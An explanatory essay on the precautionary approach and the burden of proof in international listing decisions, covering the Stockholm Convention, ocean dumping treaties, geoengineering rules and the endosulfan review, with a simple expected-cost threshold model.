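# Precaution and the burden of proof in international listing decisions

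## What a listing decision is and what it means to carry the burden of proof

Many international treaties work through lists. The body of the treaty sets out duties, such as ending production of a substance or requiring a permit to trade in it, and an annex or schedule names the items those duties apply to. Listing an item means adding it to the annex or schedule. Governments use this arrangement for toxic chemicals, wastes, endangered species and narcotic drugs because it lets them control a new item without negotiating a new treaty.

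Governments often have to make listing decisions before the science has settled. A chemical may build up in wildlife for years before anyone can show what it does there, and in the meantime governments have to decide whether suspicion is enough. The outcome then depends largely on who has the burden of proof, the legal duty to prove something. When the evidence is incomplete, the chemical stays on the market if the government that wants control must prove harm, but comes off if the manufacturer must prove safety. The precautionary approach is the rule that governments should not put off action against serious harm merely because the proof is incomplete. Both ideas have a long history in environmental law and are now applied to artificial intelligence, where people disagree over whether regulators should have to show that a capability is hazardous or developers should have to show that it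 is not.

### From proposal to binding rule

The Stockholm Convention, a 2001 treaty on chemicals that persist in the environment and accumulate in living things, has a fairly typical procedure. A member state, the proposer, submits a chemical. A review committee of experts examines the evidence, writes a risk profile (an assessment of whether the harm warrants global action) and makes a recommendation. The member states then make the final decision at the conference of the parties (COP). At its June 2022 meeting in Geneva, for example, the COP listed the industrial chemical PFHxS, its salts and related compounds. Any party unable to accept the listing had one year to object in writing, according to the notice later sent to governments, the United Nations' *Amendment to Annex A* (2022).

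The listing binds a party that does nothing during the year. Some states, however, have declared that no new listing applies to them until they formally ratify it, so they stay outside the new control if they do nothing. The University of Oregon's *Amendments to Annexes A, B and C to the Stockholm Convention* names twenty such states, among them Australia, Canada, China, India and the Russian Federation.

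Other treaties use different steps. Under CITES (1973), the convention on trade in endangered species, any party may propose a species at least 150 days before a meeting. The treaty's secretariat consults the other parties and interested bodies, and a two-thirds majority of the parties present and voting decides. A party then has 90 days to enter a reservation, after which it is treated as a non-member for trade in that species. A 1998 protocol on persistent pollutants, separate from the Stockholm Convention, requires consensus but also gives parties a one-year opt-out, according to the amended text that the UK government (2024) published. A government that objects can therefore block a listing for all parties, or allow it and opt out.

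### What the burden consists of

The burden of proof includes a duty to supply evidence and a duty to persuade, and these can fall on different parties. Suppose a government proposes a pesticide for listing, and the manufacturer holds the only long-term toxicity tests. A treaty could require the manufacturer to hand over the tests while leaving the government to convince the review committee that the pesticide is dangerous. If the tests are ambiguous, the government loses, even though the manufacturer supplied all the evidence.

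The standard of proof is how convincing the case has to be, which is separate from who has to make it. In *Reducing Uncertainty*, a student's survey of precautionary texts, Holdway describes standards ranging from the "reasonable grounds for concern" of a 1992 treaty on the north-east Atlantic to the "beyond reasonable doubt" of criminal trials. A government that needs only reasonable grounds for concern can meet its burden easily, but a manufacturer that has to prove safety with complete certainty cannot meet its burden at all because, as Holdway points out, nobody can prove the absence of all harm. A reversed burden requires whoever wants to make, sell or do something to show first that it is acceptably safe. This amounts to a ban if the standard is certainty, but requires very little if a short letter of assurance is enough.

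A listing procedure also has a default outcome, which is what happens while nobody has proved or agreed anything. Once the procedure ends, the default and the duty to persuade amount to the same rule, because the party with that duty loses if the evidence falls short. Before then, they can differ. A treaty might require the proposer to prove harm but suspend sales of the pesticide during the review, which gives the proposer what it wants for that period without any proof. A slow committee would then hurt the manufacturer, whereas it would help the manufacturer if sales could continue during the review.

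### Three strengths of precaution

Precaution is supposed to tell governments what to do in this situation, but the texts that set it out differ considerably in what they require. The mildest well-known version, and the most widely accepted, is Principle 15 of the *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992), which governments adopted at a United Nations conference. Where there are "threats of serious or irreversible damage", it bars governments from using "lack of full scientific certainty" as "a reason for postponing cost-effective measures" against environmental degradation.

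Principle 15 removes one excuse for delay. A government can still decline to act because the measure costs too much, or because it thinks the threat is minor, without breaking it. In *The Taming of the Precautionary Principle*, the law professor John Applegate (2002) divides such texts into four elements: a trigger (how serious and how well supported the threat must be), a rule on timing, a permitted response, and an expectation that someone will revisit the question as knowledge improves. He places the burden of proof in the last element, as the question of who must produce the new information, by when, and how persuasive it must be. He observes that the Rio text specifies none of these. The Stockholm Convention's own clause on scientific certainty comes from the same idea.

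A stronger group of texts calls for action. Applegate quotes a general formula from the international lawyer Arie Trouwborst, under which "preventive action ought to be taken" against a threat of environmental harm even where the information about it is inconclusive. Under this formula, a government that does nothing would have to explain why. The United Nations' 1982 World Charter for Nature, also in this group, sets a default outcome for risky activities. Holdway quotes its rule that "where potential adverse effects are not fully understood, the activities should not proceed."

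The *Wingspread Statement* (1998) goes further. It has no legal force, because its signatories were scientists, lawyers and activists at a conference convened by an American group, the Science and Environmental Health Network, but campaigners and scholars often cite it. It calls for precautionary measures when an activity raises "threats of harm to human health or the environment", without requiring that the harm be serious or irreversible. It also reverses the burden of proof, saying that the proponent of an activity, "rather than the public, should bear the burden of ...". The proponent here is the company or agency that wants to carry out the activity, whereas the proposer in a treaty procedure is the state that wants to restrict it. The quoted sentence doesn't specify a standard of proof, so, for the reasons above, it is hard to know how demanding the rule would be.

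Applegate argues that negotiators have steadily weakened the strong versions of the precautionary principle, and he favours a revival. The opponents he describes, chiefly in the United States government, the trade community and industry, hold that economic growth and new technology improve overall welfare, including health, and that precaution would displace regulation based on measured risks and costs. Their objection is strong against a rule that ignores costs but much weaker against precaution in general, since a regulator who weighs costs will often still act on limited evidence.

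### The probability at which listing pays

Let p be the probability that an item is harmful. A decision about it can go wrong in two ways. A false alarm, which is controlling an item that turns out to be harmless, causes a loss F through lost sales, more expensive substitutes and lost benefits. A missed hazard, which is leaving a harmful item uncontrolled, causes a loss M. Both losses are measured relative to the outcome of the right decision.

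| | The item is harmful (probability p) | The item is harmless (probability 1 − p) |
|---|---|---|
| List it | 0 | F |
| Leave it alone | M | 0 |

The expected cost of listing is (1 − p) × F, and the expected cost of leaving the item alone is p × M. Listing is better when the first is smaller than the second:

(1 − p) × F < p × M

F < p × (F + M)

p > F / (F + M)

If F = 5 and M = 50, in billions of dollars, the threshold is 5/55, or about 9%. At a 20% probability of harm, listing a chemical has an expected cost of 4 and not listing it has an expected cost of 10, so a regulator minimizing expected cost should list it even though it is probably harmless. At a 5% probability, the expected costs are 4.75 and 2.5, so the chemical should stay off the list. The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two costs, and when they are equal it is 50%, or "more likely than not".

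One can also use the formula in reverse, to work out how harmful a standard of proof assumes a false alarm to be, relative to a missed hazard. The Trail Smelter arbitration concerned fumes drifting from a Canadian smelter into the United States. Its 1941 award required "clear and convincing evidence" of injury, as the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the United Nations' main court, recalled in its 2025 opinion on climate change. If that phrase means a probability of about 75%, applying the standard to a listing decision makes sense only if a false alarm is three times as harmful as a missed hazard. This could be true of an important medicine with a suspected minor side effect, but it would be a strange assumption about a replaceable solvent that may contaminate groundwater for a century.

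The costs themselves are open to dispute, partly because different people bear them. Applegate cites the legal scholar Mark Geistfeld, who sees precaution mainly as a rule for placing the costs of inevitable errors on those who profit from an activity rather than on those it might injure. The formula adds up the costs regardless of who bears them. An exporting country that counts only its own costs will assign a large value to F and a small one to M, and will want far more proof than a country downstream, even if the two agree on p.

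The voting rule affects how high p must be for a listing to pass. Suppose nine governments accept the same estimate of p but have thresholds of 10%, 20% and so on up to 90%. A two-thirds majority needs six of them, so it forms once p passes 60%. Consensus forms only when p passes 90%. Requiring consensus therefore lets the government with most to lose from a listing set the standard of proof, whatever standard the treaty's text lays down.

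F is smaller if a COP can take an item off the list when better evidence clears it, because a false alarm then does harm only until the item is removed. A missed hazard with permanent effects still does as much harm as before, so the threshold falls. But F may include deaths if the item protects people from something else, which is the root of the objection that precaution, taken literally, forbids both acting and not acting.

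### When nobody can estimate the probability

The calculation needs a value for p, but in the cases that divide governments, nobody has a good estimate of it in many instances. Holdway distinguishes three situations. Under risk, people know the possible outcomes and can assign probabilities to them. Under uncertainty, they know roughly what could happen but lack the evidence to say how likely it is. Under ignorance, they don't know some of the possible outcomes, so M is missing as well as p.

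Suppose, with the same costs as before, that the members of a review committee can say only that the probability of harm, p, is between 1% and 40%. The 9% threshold falls inside that range, so the formula gives no answer. The chemical stays on sale if the proposer must show that p is above 9%, and comes off the market if the manufacturer must show that p is below 9%, because neither side can prove its case. The evidence and the costs are the same in both cases, so the outcome depends on who carries the burden of proof. The committee could insist on a best guess, as many decision theorists would recommend. But the members' guesses would presumably be spread over much the same range, and the treaty would still need a rule for when they fail to agree.

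Evidence about a class of items can still guide the choice of default, even when little is known about each one. Take a hundred chemicals that nobody can assess individually, with F and M still at 5 and 50. If twenty are harmful, the loss from leaving all hundred on the market is 20 × 50 = 1,000, and the loss from keeping them all off is 80 × 5 = 400. If only five are harmful, the losses are 250 and 475, so the permissive default is better. The better default changes at about nine harmful chemicals in a hundred, which is the earlier threshold applied to the class. A default that halts an activity is therefore easier to defend for a group of substances with a bad record than for everything people might want to make or do, which is roughly the scope the Wingspread signatories had in mind.

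A default also affects how much evidence people gather. Gathering it is neither simple nor cheap, as Monika Ambrus notes in *The Precautionary Principle and a Fair Allocation of the Burden of Proof* (2012). If sales can continue until someone proves harm, a manufacturer that suspects its product is harmful is better off not testing it. If sales must wait for proof of safety, the manufacturer has good reason to run tests, but also some reason to design them to favor the product. Requiring proof of safety also keeps some harmless substances off the market for good, because nobody will pay to test a substance with a tiny market.

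### What international courts have said

A treaty can settle all this in its text, but many do not, and states have then argued in court that precaution by itself shifts the burden. The leading ruling is the International Court of Justice's *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay (Argentina v. Uruguay)* (2010). Argentina had sued Uruguay under a 1975 treaty between them over pulp mills on their shared river. It argued that the treaty's precautionary approach reversed the burden of proof, or at least that the treaty placed the burden equally on both sides. Uruguay replied that no provision of the treaty reversed the burden.

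The court agreed with Uruguay. A party that asserts a fact has to establish it, whether it is bringing the case or defending it. The judges thought precaution might be relevant to interpreting the treaty, but it did not follow that it "operates as a reversal of the burden of proof". They did, however, distinguish the duty to prove a claim from the duty to provide evidence. Argentina had to first present evidence for its claims, but Uruguay was still expected to co-operate by providing any evidence it held that could help the court. In a separate opinion, Judge Antônio Augusto Cançado Trindade thought that his colleagues had missed "a unique occasion" by declining to dwell on the general principles of environmental law, including precaution, when both countries had invoked them.

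*Pulp Mills* was a ruling on a dispute between states, not on listing. Ambrus distinguishes the settlement of disputes from decision-making between states. In decision-making, one reading of precaution requires the proponent of an activity to show that it will be harmless. States had asked for the same shift in disputes but, when she wrote in 2012, had never obtained it. A COP is a decision-making body, and nothing in the judgment prevents its members from writing whatever burden they like into their treaty.

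Caroline Foster's *Science and the Precautionary Principle in International Courts and Tribunals* (2011) makes the fullest argument that courts should go further. She argues that the ordinary rules of proof suit disputes about past events, where somebody can in principle establish what happened. Environmental disputes increasingly concern harm that has not happened yet. When it is established that the science is uncertain, it may be unfair for a state to lose merely because it could not meet the burden of proof. Foster proposes partly reversing the burden, which she calls a "precautionary prima facie case approach". A prima facie case is one strong enough to succeed unless the other side answers it. A state would still have to prove that a risk is sufficiently serious, but would not need scientific certainty about its dimensions. This would help both a state complaining of a neighbour's pollution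 and a state defending a health measure against a complaint under trade law.

In the chapter *Reversing the burden of proof to give effect to the precautionary principle* (2011), Foster addresses the obvious objections that rules on proof ought to be predictable and that courts normally presume states are complying with the law. She answers that reaching the factually correct result is important but may sometimes have to yield to fair procedure and the protection of health and the environment, and that courts may already have the inherent power to adjust the burden. She would reverse it only in exceptional cases. Her scheme still depends heavily on the word "sufficiently", because it is close to the ordinary rule if the bar for a serious risk is high and close to Wingspread if the bar is low.

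There is some disagreement about whether the law has changed since then. Kandala (2024), in *Contemporary International Environmental Law*, reports a shift in the burden between developers and the people their activities affect. Two recent advisory opinions on climate change strengthen precaution more clearly than they shift the burden. In the first, the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS, 2024) advised that states do not need scientific certainty before regulating marine pollution from greenhouse gases, and that without it they "must apply the precautionary approach". This obligation to act is considerably firmer than Principle 15. The tribunal also held that the care required of a state rises with risk, which it defined as both the probability and the severity of harm, the same two quantities used in the threshold formula.

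The International Court of Justice took a similar position in 2025. States have a duty of due diligence, which means they must do their best to prevent significant environmental harm, and a state fails in that duty if it disregards "plausible indications of potential risks". The court added that states must "actively pursue" the scientific information they need to assess the probability and seriousness of harm, so far as their capabilities allow. This changes the emphasis on who must supply evidence, because a government cannot wait for others to document the damage that activities on its territory may do.

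In its opinion, the court held that a state that is outside one or more of the climate treaties and does not co-operate with the members in an equivalent way has "the full burden of demonstrating" that its policies conform to customary law, the unwritten law that binds all states. Foster, in *Stringent due diligence under customary international law*, wonders whether the judges were signalling a reversal of the usual burden. It is a fair question with practical consequences, since she names the United States, then withdrawing from the Paris Agreement, as a country that customary law would continue to bind. But the holding covers few states, and it requires them to show that their conduct is lawful, not that an activity is harmless. States that comply fully with the climate treaties get roughly the opposite treatment, because the court took their compliance to suggest that they substantially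 meet their customary duties as well. *Pulp Mills* is the closer precedent for a contested case about whether a particular factory or chemical does harm.

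## Ocean dumping: from a list of banned wastes to a list of permitted ones

*Pulp Mills* left governments free to decide who bears the burden of proof when they write a treaty. The countries that regulate waste dumping at sea had already shifted that burden in 1996, when they wrote a replacement for their 1972 treaty. The old treaty let ships with a permit dump any waste that governments had not banned. The new one allows only the kinds of waste on a short list, and ships still need a permit to dump them.

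### The lists of 1972

The London Convention of 1972 sorts waste into three groups. Annex I bans the dumping of the worst materials, such as mercury compounds, persistent plastics and high-level radioactive waste. Substances in Annex II, including arsenic, lead, cyanides and pesticides, need a special permit, according to a summary by the South African Government. Everything else needs only a general permit. National authorities issue the permits and must consider the composition of the waste, the dumping site, the possible effects on marine life and whether there is a practical way to treat or dispose of the waste on land.

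The convention always regulated dumping, but a waste that nobody had studied fell into the third group, where permits were easiest to get. A government that wanted to ban it had to persuade enough others to win a two-thirds vote to move it to Annex I.

### The radioactive waste moratorium

Countries could legally dump low-level radioactive waste, which includes contaminated clothing and equipment, if they had a special permit. In February 1983 the member states passed a resolution calling for a halt to all radioactive dumping until a group of experts had reported. Britain had been dumping such waste and did not accept that the resolution bound it. "No such moratorium is in force", a minister told Parliament that April, according to Hansard's *HC Deb 14 April 1983 vol 40 cc452-3W* (1983). He said the suspension was voluntary and the convention and its annexes still provided for dumping low-level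 waste. He was right about the law, but Britain stopped anyway. By 1985 the member states believed that every country that dumped radioactive waste had stopped, but a Russian government report disclosed in 1993 that the Soviet Union had continued dumping it in the Arctic and the Far East.

In their 1985 report, the experts acknowledged gaps in the science that would have to be filled before a rigorous assessment was possible. The member states then agreed to a new suspension without an end date in *Resolution LDC.21(9) Dumping of Radioactive Wastes at Sea*, published by the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations shipping agency that hosts their meetings. The suspension would last until several studies were complete. One would cover the political, legal, economic and social aspects of dumping, and another the costs and risks of disposal on land. The International Atomic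 Energy Agency would advise on technical matters, such as an upper limit on the radiation dose from dumping and the level below which waste need not count as radioactive.

The governments' most demanding request was to find out whether anyone could prove that dumping "will not harm human life and/or cause significant damage to the marine environment". Formally, this only commissioned a study and placed no duty on the dumping states. In practice, it came close to reversing the burden of proof, because a state that wanted to comply with the resolution had to wait for the answer before dumping. The standard of proof was also nearly impossible to meet. Damage to the sea had to be significant to count, but any harm to human life counted, and radiation protection conventionally assumes that even a tiny dose carries some risk.

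A year earlier, the same governments had set a more reasonable standard for burying radioactive waste under the seabed, one that an applicant could conceivably meet. They could not agree on whether the convention covered the practice, but they agreed that nobody should do it until someone had shown it to be technically feasible and environmentally acceptable, as a minister explained in Hansard's *HC Deb 16 April 1985 vol 77 c120W* (1985). In 1990 the member states extended the moratorium to seabed repositories reached from the sea, according to a list of resolutions kept by Shanghai Maritime University.

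### The 1993 ban and the complaint about politics

In November 1993 the member states turned the moratorium into a binding ban. Thirty-seven countries voted in favour and none against, according to the Los Angeles Times' *37 Nations Vote to Ban Dumping of Nuclear Waste in Oceans*. Belgium, Britain, China, France and Russia abstained. Each member had 100 days to opt out, and the meeting also decided that radioactive dumping would be reviewed in a study within 25 years. Britain fully supported a ban on dumping industrial waste at the same meeting, as the government reported in Hansard's *HC Deb 25 November 1993 vol 233 cc118-9W* (1993), so it was not resisting precaution in general.

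The ban was politically easy for most of the 37 countries that voted for it, because they had no radioactive dumping to give up. It affected Russia more, since Russia had dumped liquid radioactive waste in the Sea of Japan only weeks before the vote. Britain, France and Belgium abstained, but the ban changed little for them. As The Independent pointed out at the time, a separate regional agreement already barred all three from resuming dumping for 15 years.

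In the threshold formula, the loss from a false alarm, F, looked small. If F is 1 and the loss from a missed hazard, M, is 50, a ban is justified once the probability of harm passes about 2%. But nobody had measured F. The 1985 resolution noted that no comparison between dumping at sea and disposal on land existed. Waste kept on land might end up closer to people, and a badly run site could do more harm than the dumping it replaced. When countries with nuclear industries suspended dumping, it was still an assumption that they could store or bury their low-level waste safely at moderate cost, though a plausible one that probably made the ban tolerable to them.

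Supporters of dumping complained that political decisions had gone beyond the science. They were largely right, and the governments were fairly open about it. In the 1985 resolution they accepted that social factors "may outweigh those of a purely scientific and technical nature", a point they credited to the experts. The complaint is weaker as an objection to the ban, because science cannot settle how much risk the people of one country should bear for the convenience of another's nuclear industry, and thin evidence can justify a ban if the threshold for one is low. But it does count against treating the moratorium as a model of how to test evidence. Nobody had specified a finding that would end the moratorium, so the dumping states had little reason to think that better research would change the outcome.

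### The reverse list of 1996

By the end of 1993, the convention banned the dumping of radioactive and industrial waste and, with some exceptions, burning waste at sea. The industrial ban grew out of a 1990 decision, IMO's *Resolution LDC.43(13) Phasing Out Sea Disposal of Industrial Waste*, which defined industrial waste broadly but excluded inert materials and uncontaminated organic matter of natural origin. The wastes that ships could still legally dump were then few enough to list, so switching to a list of permitted wastes was a smaller change than it sounds, at least for wastes that people already knew about.

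The London Protocol, adopted in 1996 and in force since 2006, replaces the convention for the countries that join it. Under the precautionary approach in Article 3, they must take "appropriate preventative measures" (treaty text at Tax-Fin-Lex) when there is reason to believe that material put into the sea is likely to cause harm, even without conclusive evidence of cause and effect. This is firmer than the Rio principle because it requires action and is not limited to serious harm. But someone must still show a reason for concern, so the clause does not by itself reverse the burden of proof.

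Article 4 of the 1996 London Protocol prohibits the dumping of any waste or other matter except what Annex 1 lists. The original entries were dredged material, sewage sludge, fish waste, ships and platforms, inert geological material, natural organic material, and bulky items such as steel and concrete from places like small islands that have no other practical way to dispose of them. Listing an item in Annex 1 makes it eligible for dumping, the opposite of what listing does under the Stockholm Convention. A new kind of waste is prohibited by default. The European Union later took a similar approach with REACH, which bars companies from selling chemicals without safety data.

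A place on the list is not permission to dump. Whoever wants to dump a listed waste must apply to a national authority and go through the assessment in Annex 2:

1. The applicant looks for ways to produce less of the waste, and then for alternatives such as reusing, recycling or treating it. The authority must refuse a permit if a suitable alternative exists that carries no undue risk or disproportionate cost.
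2. The applicant describes the waste, including its chemistry and toxicity. If the description is too poor to support an assessment, the waste may not go into the sea.
3. The applicant selects a site and predicts the effects in an "impact hypothesis", a short statement of what the dumping is expected to do. If there is too little information to predict them, the authority should not consider dumping any further.
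4. The authority sets conditions, and monitoring then tests whether the prediction was right.

Missing information counts against the applicant at steps 2 and 3, whereas under a banned list it usually helps the applicant. The standard is much easier to meet than the one in the 1985 resolution, because the applicant has to predict the effects and keep them acceptable rather than prove that there will be none. The comparison with alternatives also fills the gap that governments had noticed in 1985. Article 3 supports this comparison with a duty not to move damage from one part of the environment to another, a duty included in the summary by Ecolex, an environmental law database. The main weakness is that each country assesses its own applicants, so a lenient authority can make the system much less strict.

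Adding an entry to Annex 1 takes a two-thirds vote of the members present and voting. The entry takes effect after 100 days, except for countries that object. The proposal must be based on scientific or technical considerations, although members may also weigh legal, social and economic ones. The main example is carbon dioxide, which governments added so that countries could store captured emissions under the seabed. According to i-law's *The Ratification of Maritime Conventions*, they adopted the change on 2 November 2006 and it took effect 100 days later, on 10 February 2007. In 2022 they used the same procedure to remove sewage sludge from the list.

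The nine governments in the earlier example have thresholds from 10% to 90%. Under a two-thirds rule, six of them must agree to add a waste to either kind of list. They add it to a banned list only if the probability of harm is above 60%, and to a permitted list only if it is below 40%. A waste with a 50% chance of being harmful can therefore be dumped if the treaty lists banned wastes, but not if it lists permitted ones. If the treaty required consensus, the cut-offs would be 90% and 10%, so the choice of list matters most when the voting rule makes change difficult.

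### Geoengineering, which the reverse list did not clearly cover

A reverse list prohibits anything that has not been approved, so it should handle new technology well. The first real test was ocean fertilization, which means adding iron or other nutrients to the sea to make plankton grow and absorb carbon dioxide. It exposed a gap in the Protocol's definition of dumping, which excludes material placed in the sea for a purpose other than disposal, as long as this does not conflict with the treaty's aims. A company spreading iron to remove carbon could argue that its purpose was not disposal and that it was therefore not dumping.

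In 2008 the member states resolved that the treaties covered ocean fertilization. Countries could allow research under conditions, but deployment "should not be allowed", according to Columbia Law School's *International Governance of mCDR* (2025). The resolution was not binding, so in 2013 the states adopted an amendment to put the policy into law. The amendment covers deliberate interventions that manipulate natural processes in the sea and could have harmful effects, whether or not they are meant to counter climate change.

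The amendment only partly follows the reverse list. The Centre for International Law's *2013 Amendment to the 1996 Protocol* (2013) shows that the restrictions apply only to techniques that governments have listed in a new Annex 4, which so far contains only ocean fertilization. A country might still treat an unlisted technique as dumping if it conflicts with the treaty's aims. IMO's web page *Marine geoengineering* describes Annex 4 as a "positive list" from which only methods "proven safe" may proceed. That is a poor description, because a government that wants to restrict a new technique under the amendment must first persuade other governments to list it.

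Once a technique is on the list, the burden of proof moves to whoever wants to use it. Ocean fertilization is banned except for legitimate scientific research, which requires a permit. Researchers must explain why they could not get the answer another way, submit to peer review, commit to publishing the results and secure funding before they start. If there is too little information to determine the likely effects, the proposal "shall not be considered further". Reversing the burden of proof would by itself prevent the trials that could supply the missing evidence, and the research exception partly solves this problem. But under the amendment, an experiment should also bring no direct financial gain. This seems to rule out a company that pays for trials by selling carbon credits from them, and member states are still discussing how to interpret it.

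The geoengineering amendment was still not in force in the spring of 2026, so all this remains largely theoretical. Because it changes the Protocol's articles as well as its annexes, two-thirds of the fifty-odd parties must formally accept it. IMO lists only nine acceptances: Australia, Croatia, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and the United Kingdom. The amendment allowing carbon dioxide storage entered into force in 100 days because it changed only an annex. A 2009 amendment allowing countries to export carbon dioxide for storage also received too few acceptances, and in 2019 its supporters settled for applying it provisionally.

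In the meantime the parties have relied on statements. In 2023 they warned that four further techniques could have widespread, long-lasting or severe effects, and said that all activities other than legitimate research should be deferred, according to IMO's *Marine geoengineering* (2023). The following year they considered a draft resolution to add techniques for removing carbon dioxide to Annex 4. Ocean Visions' *Statement on Proposed Marine Geoengineering Resolution* (2024), a letter from an American group that promotes ocean-based climate measures, urged them to take no action on the resolution. They did not add any techniques. According to IMO's *Statement on Marine Geoengineering*, in 2025 the parties noted that private companies were among those carrying out marine geoengineering, and agreed on a plan to win more ratifications and on further work on listing new techniques. They asked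 for a report in October 2026.

The conditions that made the radioactive waste ban easy are mostly missing for ocean carbon removal. The number of projects is growing, and a false alarm could hold back a technique that would have removed a lot of carbon dioxide safely. Nobody knows yet whether any of them would. The scientific advisers whose findings the parties considered in 2025 said ocean carbon removal was at an early stage, with significant gaps in knowledge, and called for more research. That is a reasonable argument for permitting trials while prohibiting deployment, as the 2013 amendment does for fertilization, but it gives countries that see a future industry in these techniques little reason to hurry to ratify the amendment.

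## Endosulfan and the Stockholm Convention's rule on scientific certainty

Under the Stockholm Convention, unlike the London Protocol, a chemical stays legal until governments list it, so the governments that want to control it have to make the case. To help them, negotiators included a provision that a lack of full scientific certainty shall not prevent a proposal from proceeding. The provision's first hard test was endosulfan, an insecticide that the European Community and its member states proposed for listing in 2007. India, the largest producer, resisted until 2011, and the review committee, which had always decided by consensus, resorted to voting at every stage.

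The Stockholm Convention covers persistent organic pollutants, which are harmful chemicals that break down slowly, build up in living things and travel long distances. The initial list had twelve of them, including eight pesticides, PCBs and dioxins. Annex A is for chemicals that countries must eliminate, Annex B for those they must restrict, and Annex C for unintended by-products. DDT is in Annex B because some countries need it against malaria. Most of the chemicals that the convention's review committee considered in its first years were already largely out of use, according to the *Summary report, 13–17 October 2008* (2008) by the International Institute for Sustainable Development, which covers environmental negotiations. Endosulfan was still on sale in much of the world, so listing it would have financial costs.

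### The steps in Article 8

Article 8 sets out the procedure, in the text reproduced in the Centre for International Law's *2001 Stockholm Convention on Persistent Organic Pollutants* (2001):

1. **Screening (Annex D).** The proposer submits evidence that the chemical persists, accumulates, travels and does harm. The Persistent Organic Pollutants Review Committee (POPRC), made up of 31 experts whom governments nominate, checks it against the criteria. Some are numerical. A half-life in soil of more than six months is enough for persistence, for example, but the committee can also accept other evidence.
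2. **Risk profile (Annex E).** The committee collects information from governments and observers and decides whether the chemical is likely to do enough harm, far from where people use it, to justify global action.
3. **Risk management evaluation (Annex F).** The committee looks at possible controls, their costs and the alternatives, and then makes a recommendation.
4. **Decision.** The COP decides "in a precautionary manner" whether to list the chemical and on what terms.

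The order of the steps keeps costs out of the first two. In the threshold formula's terms, the committee is supposed to form a view of p, the probability of harm, before anyone discusses F, the cost of a false alarm. The separation is incomplete because deciding whether "global action is warranted" is partly a judgement about what is worth doing.

Both bodies must try for consensus and may vote only as a last resort. The committee then needs two-thirds of the members present and voting, and the COP needs three-quarters of the parties present and voting. The rules on appeals favour the proposer. If the committee rejects a proposal, the proposer can ask for another review and, if that fails too, take the matter to the COP. A government that thinks the committee was wrong to let a proposal through has no such appeal and must wait for the final decision.

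### What the certainty clause settles

The clause is in paragraph 7(a), which deals with the risk profile. The proposal proceeds if the committee decides that the chemical's long-range spread is likely to cause significant harm to health or the environment, "such that global action is warranted". The next sentence reads, "Lack of full scientific certainty shall not prevent the proposal from proceeding."

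Read literally, the clause on scientific certainty adds very little. It applies only after the committee has found harm to be likely, and by then the previous sentence of the Convention already requires the proposal to go forward. The clause does more if it also applies to the finding itself, so that members may not refuse to call harm likely merely because the proof is incomplete. The committee read it this way for endosulfan.

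Even on that reading, the clause only rules out certainty as the standard of proof, without setting another. "Likely" could mean more probable than not, or a realistic possibility. Suppose it means a probability above 50%. In the earlier example, listing is the better choice once the probability of harm passes 9%. A chemical with a 20% chance of being harmful should then go on the list, but the committee could not call the harm likely. The clause would not help, because members could be quite confident in the 20% figure.

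The text also leaves open what counts as evidence. It does not rank field measurements above laboratory tests or computer models, or specify how much weight to give unpublished data. It only partly settles who must prove the case. The proposer supplies the evidence for screening, but the committee then writes the risk profile from whatever governments, companies and campaigners send in. The convention does not require manufacturers to test anything, and its preamble only stresses the importance of their providing information on hazards. Supporters of listing still have to persuade others, because they need the votes, and sales can continue throughout the review.

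The COP's instruction to decide "in a precautionary manner" is looser still. It applies to a decision on "whether to list", so a government can vote against a listing and still say it took precaution into account. VanderZwaag (2011), in *The Precautionary Approach and the International Control of Toxic Chemicals*, calls the listing rule "a rather weak version of precaution". The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2003) somewhat overstated what the Europeans had obtained when it described the whole convention as "based on the precautionary principle".

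### How the wording came about

Technical experts designed the three reviews in 1998 and 1999, and governments argued about precaution until the last night of the negotiations, in Johannesburg in December 2000. The European Union wanted the "precautionary principle" in the preamble, the objective and the general obligations, according to IISD's *Summary report, 4–9 December 2000* (2000). The United States said the treaty was inherently precautionary and opposed renegotiating what governments had agreed at Rio. Canada and Australia also wanted the Rio wording, and warned against undefined and ambiguous references. Several developing countries, including Tanzania, Malaysia and Zambia, supported referring to the principle, while Iran asked for a clear definition and an account of what applying it would cost.

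New Zealand presented a draft for the listing article by a group of non-European developed countries that included the United States and Canada. According to IISD's *Daily report for 7 December 2000* (2000), Canada argued in the debate that the precautionary principle was no substitute for science. Russia and Pakistan were uneasy about using the precautionary approach in that article at all.

On Saturday evening the delegates accepted a preamble that reaffirmed the Rio principle, but the European Union entered a reservation. Early on Sunday morning Canada proposed a compromise, saying that precaution "underlies the concerns of all the Parties" and is "embedded within" the convention, and both camps supported it. The convention's objective refers to Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration. According to IISD's running account of that night, the negotiators also put precautionary language into the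 listing article, including the instruction to the COP.

The United States therefore kept the Rio definition, and the European Union got precaution into the part of the treaty that governs new chemicals, but neither got a rule on the burden of proof. In one respect the certainty clause is firmer than its Rio model, which protects only "cost-effective measures" from delay. The Stockholm clause has no cost test, although costs are considered at the next stage.

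### Screening endosulfan, October 2008

The committee postponed the European proposal in 2007 because much of its data came from a risk assessment that was not yet public. When the committee took up the proposal a year later, India and China objected that the postponement had been unlawful. Their objection had a basis in the text of Article 8, which requires the committee either to accept a proposal at screening or to set it aside, and does not mention postponement. The convention's legal adviser replied that the committee had followed due procedure, and the members voted 24 to 2 to go ahead.

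José Tarazona, a Spanish expert, presented the evidence. Endosulfan had a half-life in soil of more than six months, and some studies had found it in aquatic organisms at over 5,000 times its concentration in the surrounding water, the convention's threshold for accumulation. It was highly toxic to people and wildlife, with effects on the nervous system and possibly on hormones. Measurements in the Arctic confirmed that it travelled long distances.

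India disputed all of this. Its expert said that the half-life depended on conditions and that several studies showed too little accumulation. He also said that the proposal relied on unpublished sources, outdated methods and laboratory tests, with hardly any data from the tropics, and that the drafters had "cherry picked" the figures on persistence. China argued that farmers used endosulfan in so many countries that nobody could tell long-range transport from local use. Sierra Leone, which was not defending an industry, shared India's concern about hot climates.

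The evidence on long-range transport was the hardest to dispute. The French member pointed out that endosulfan had been found in the Arctic and the Antarctic, where nobody used it. The objection about the tropics was reasonable but weaker than it sounded. The chair, Reiner Arndt of Germany, observed that these chemicals evaporate more easily in warm climates, so one that disappears quickly from a hot field may have moved elsewhere. The evidence on accumulation was more evenly balanced. Japan's expert thought that endosulfan met the criteria overall but still had doubts about which of the measures it satisfied.

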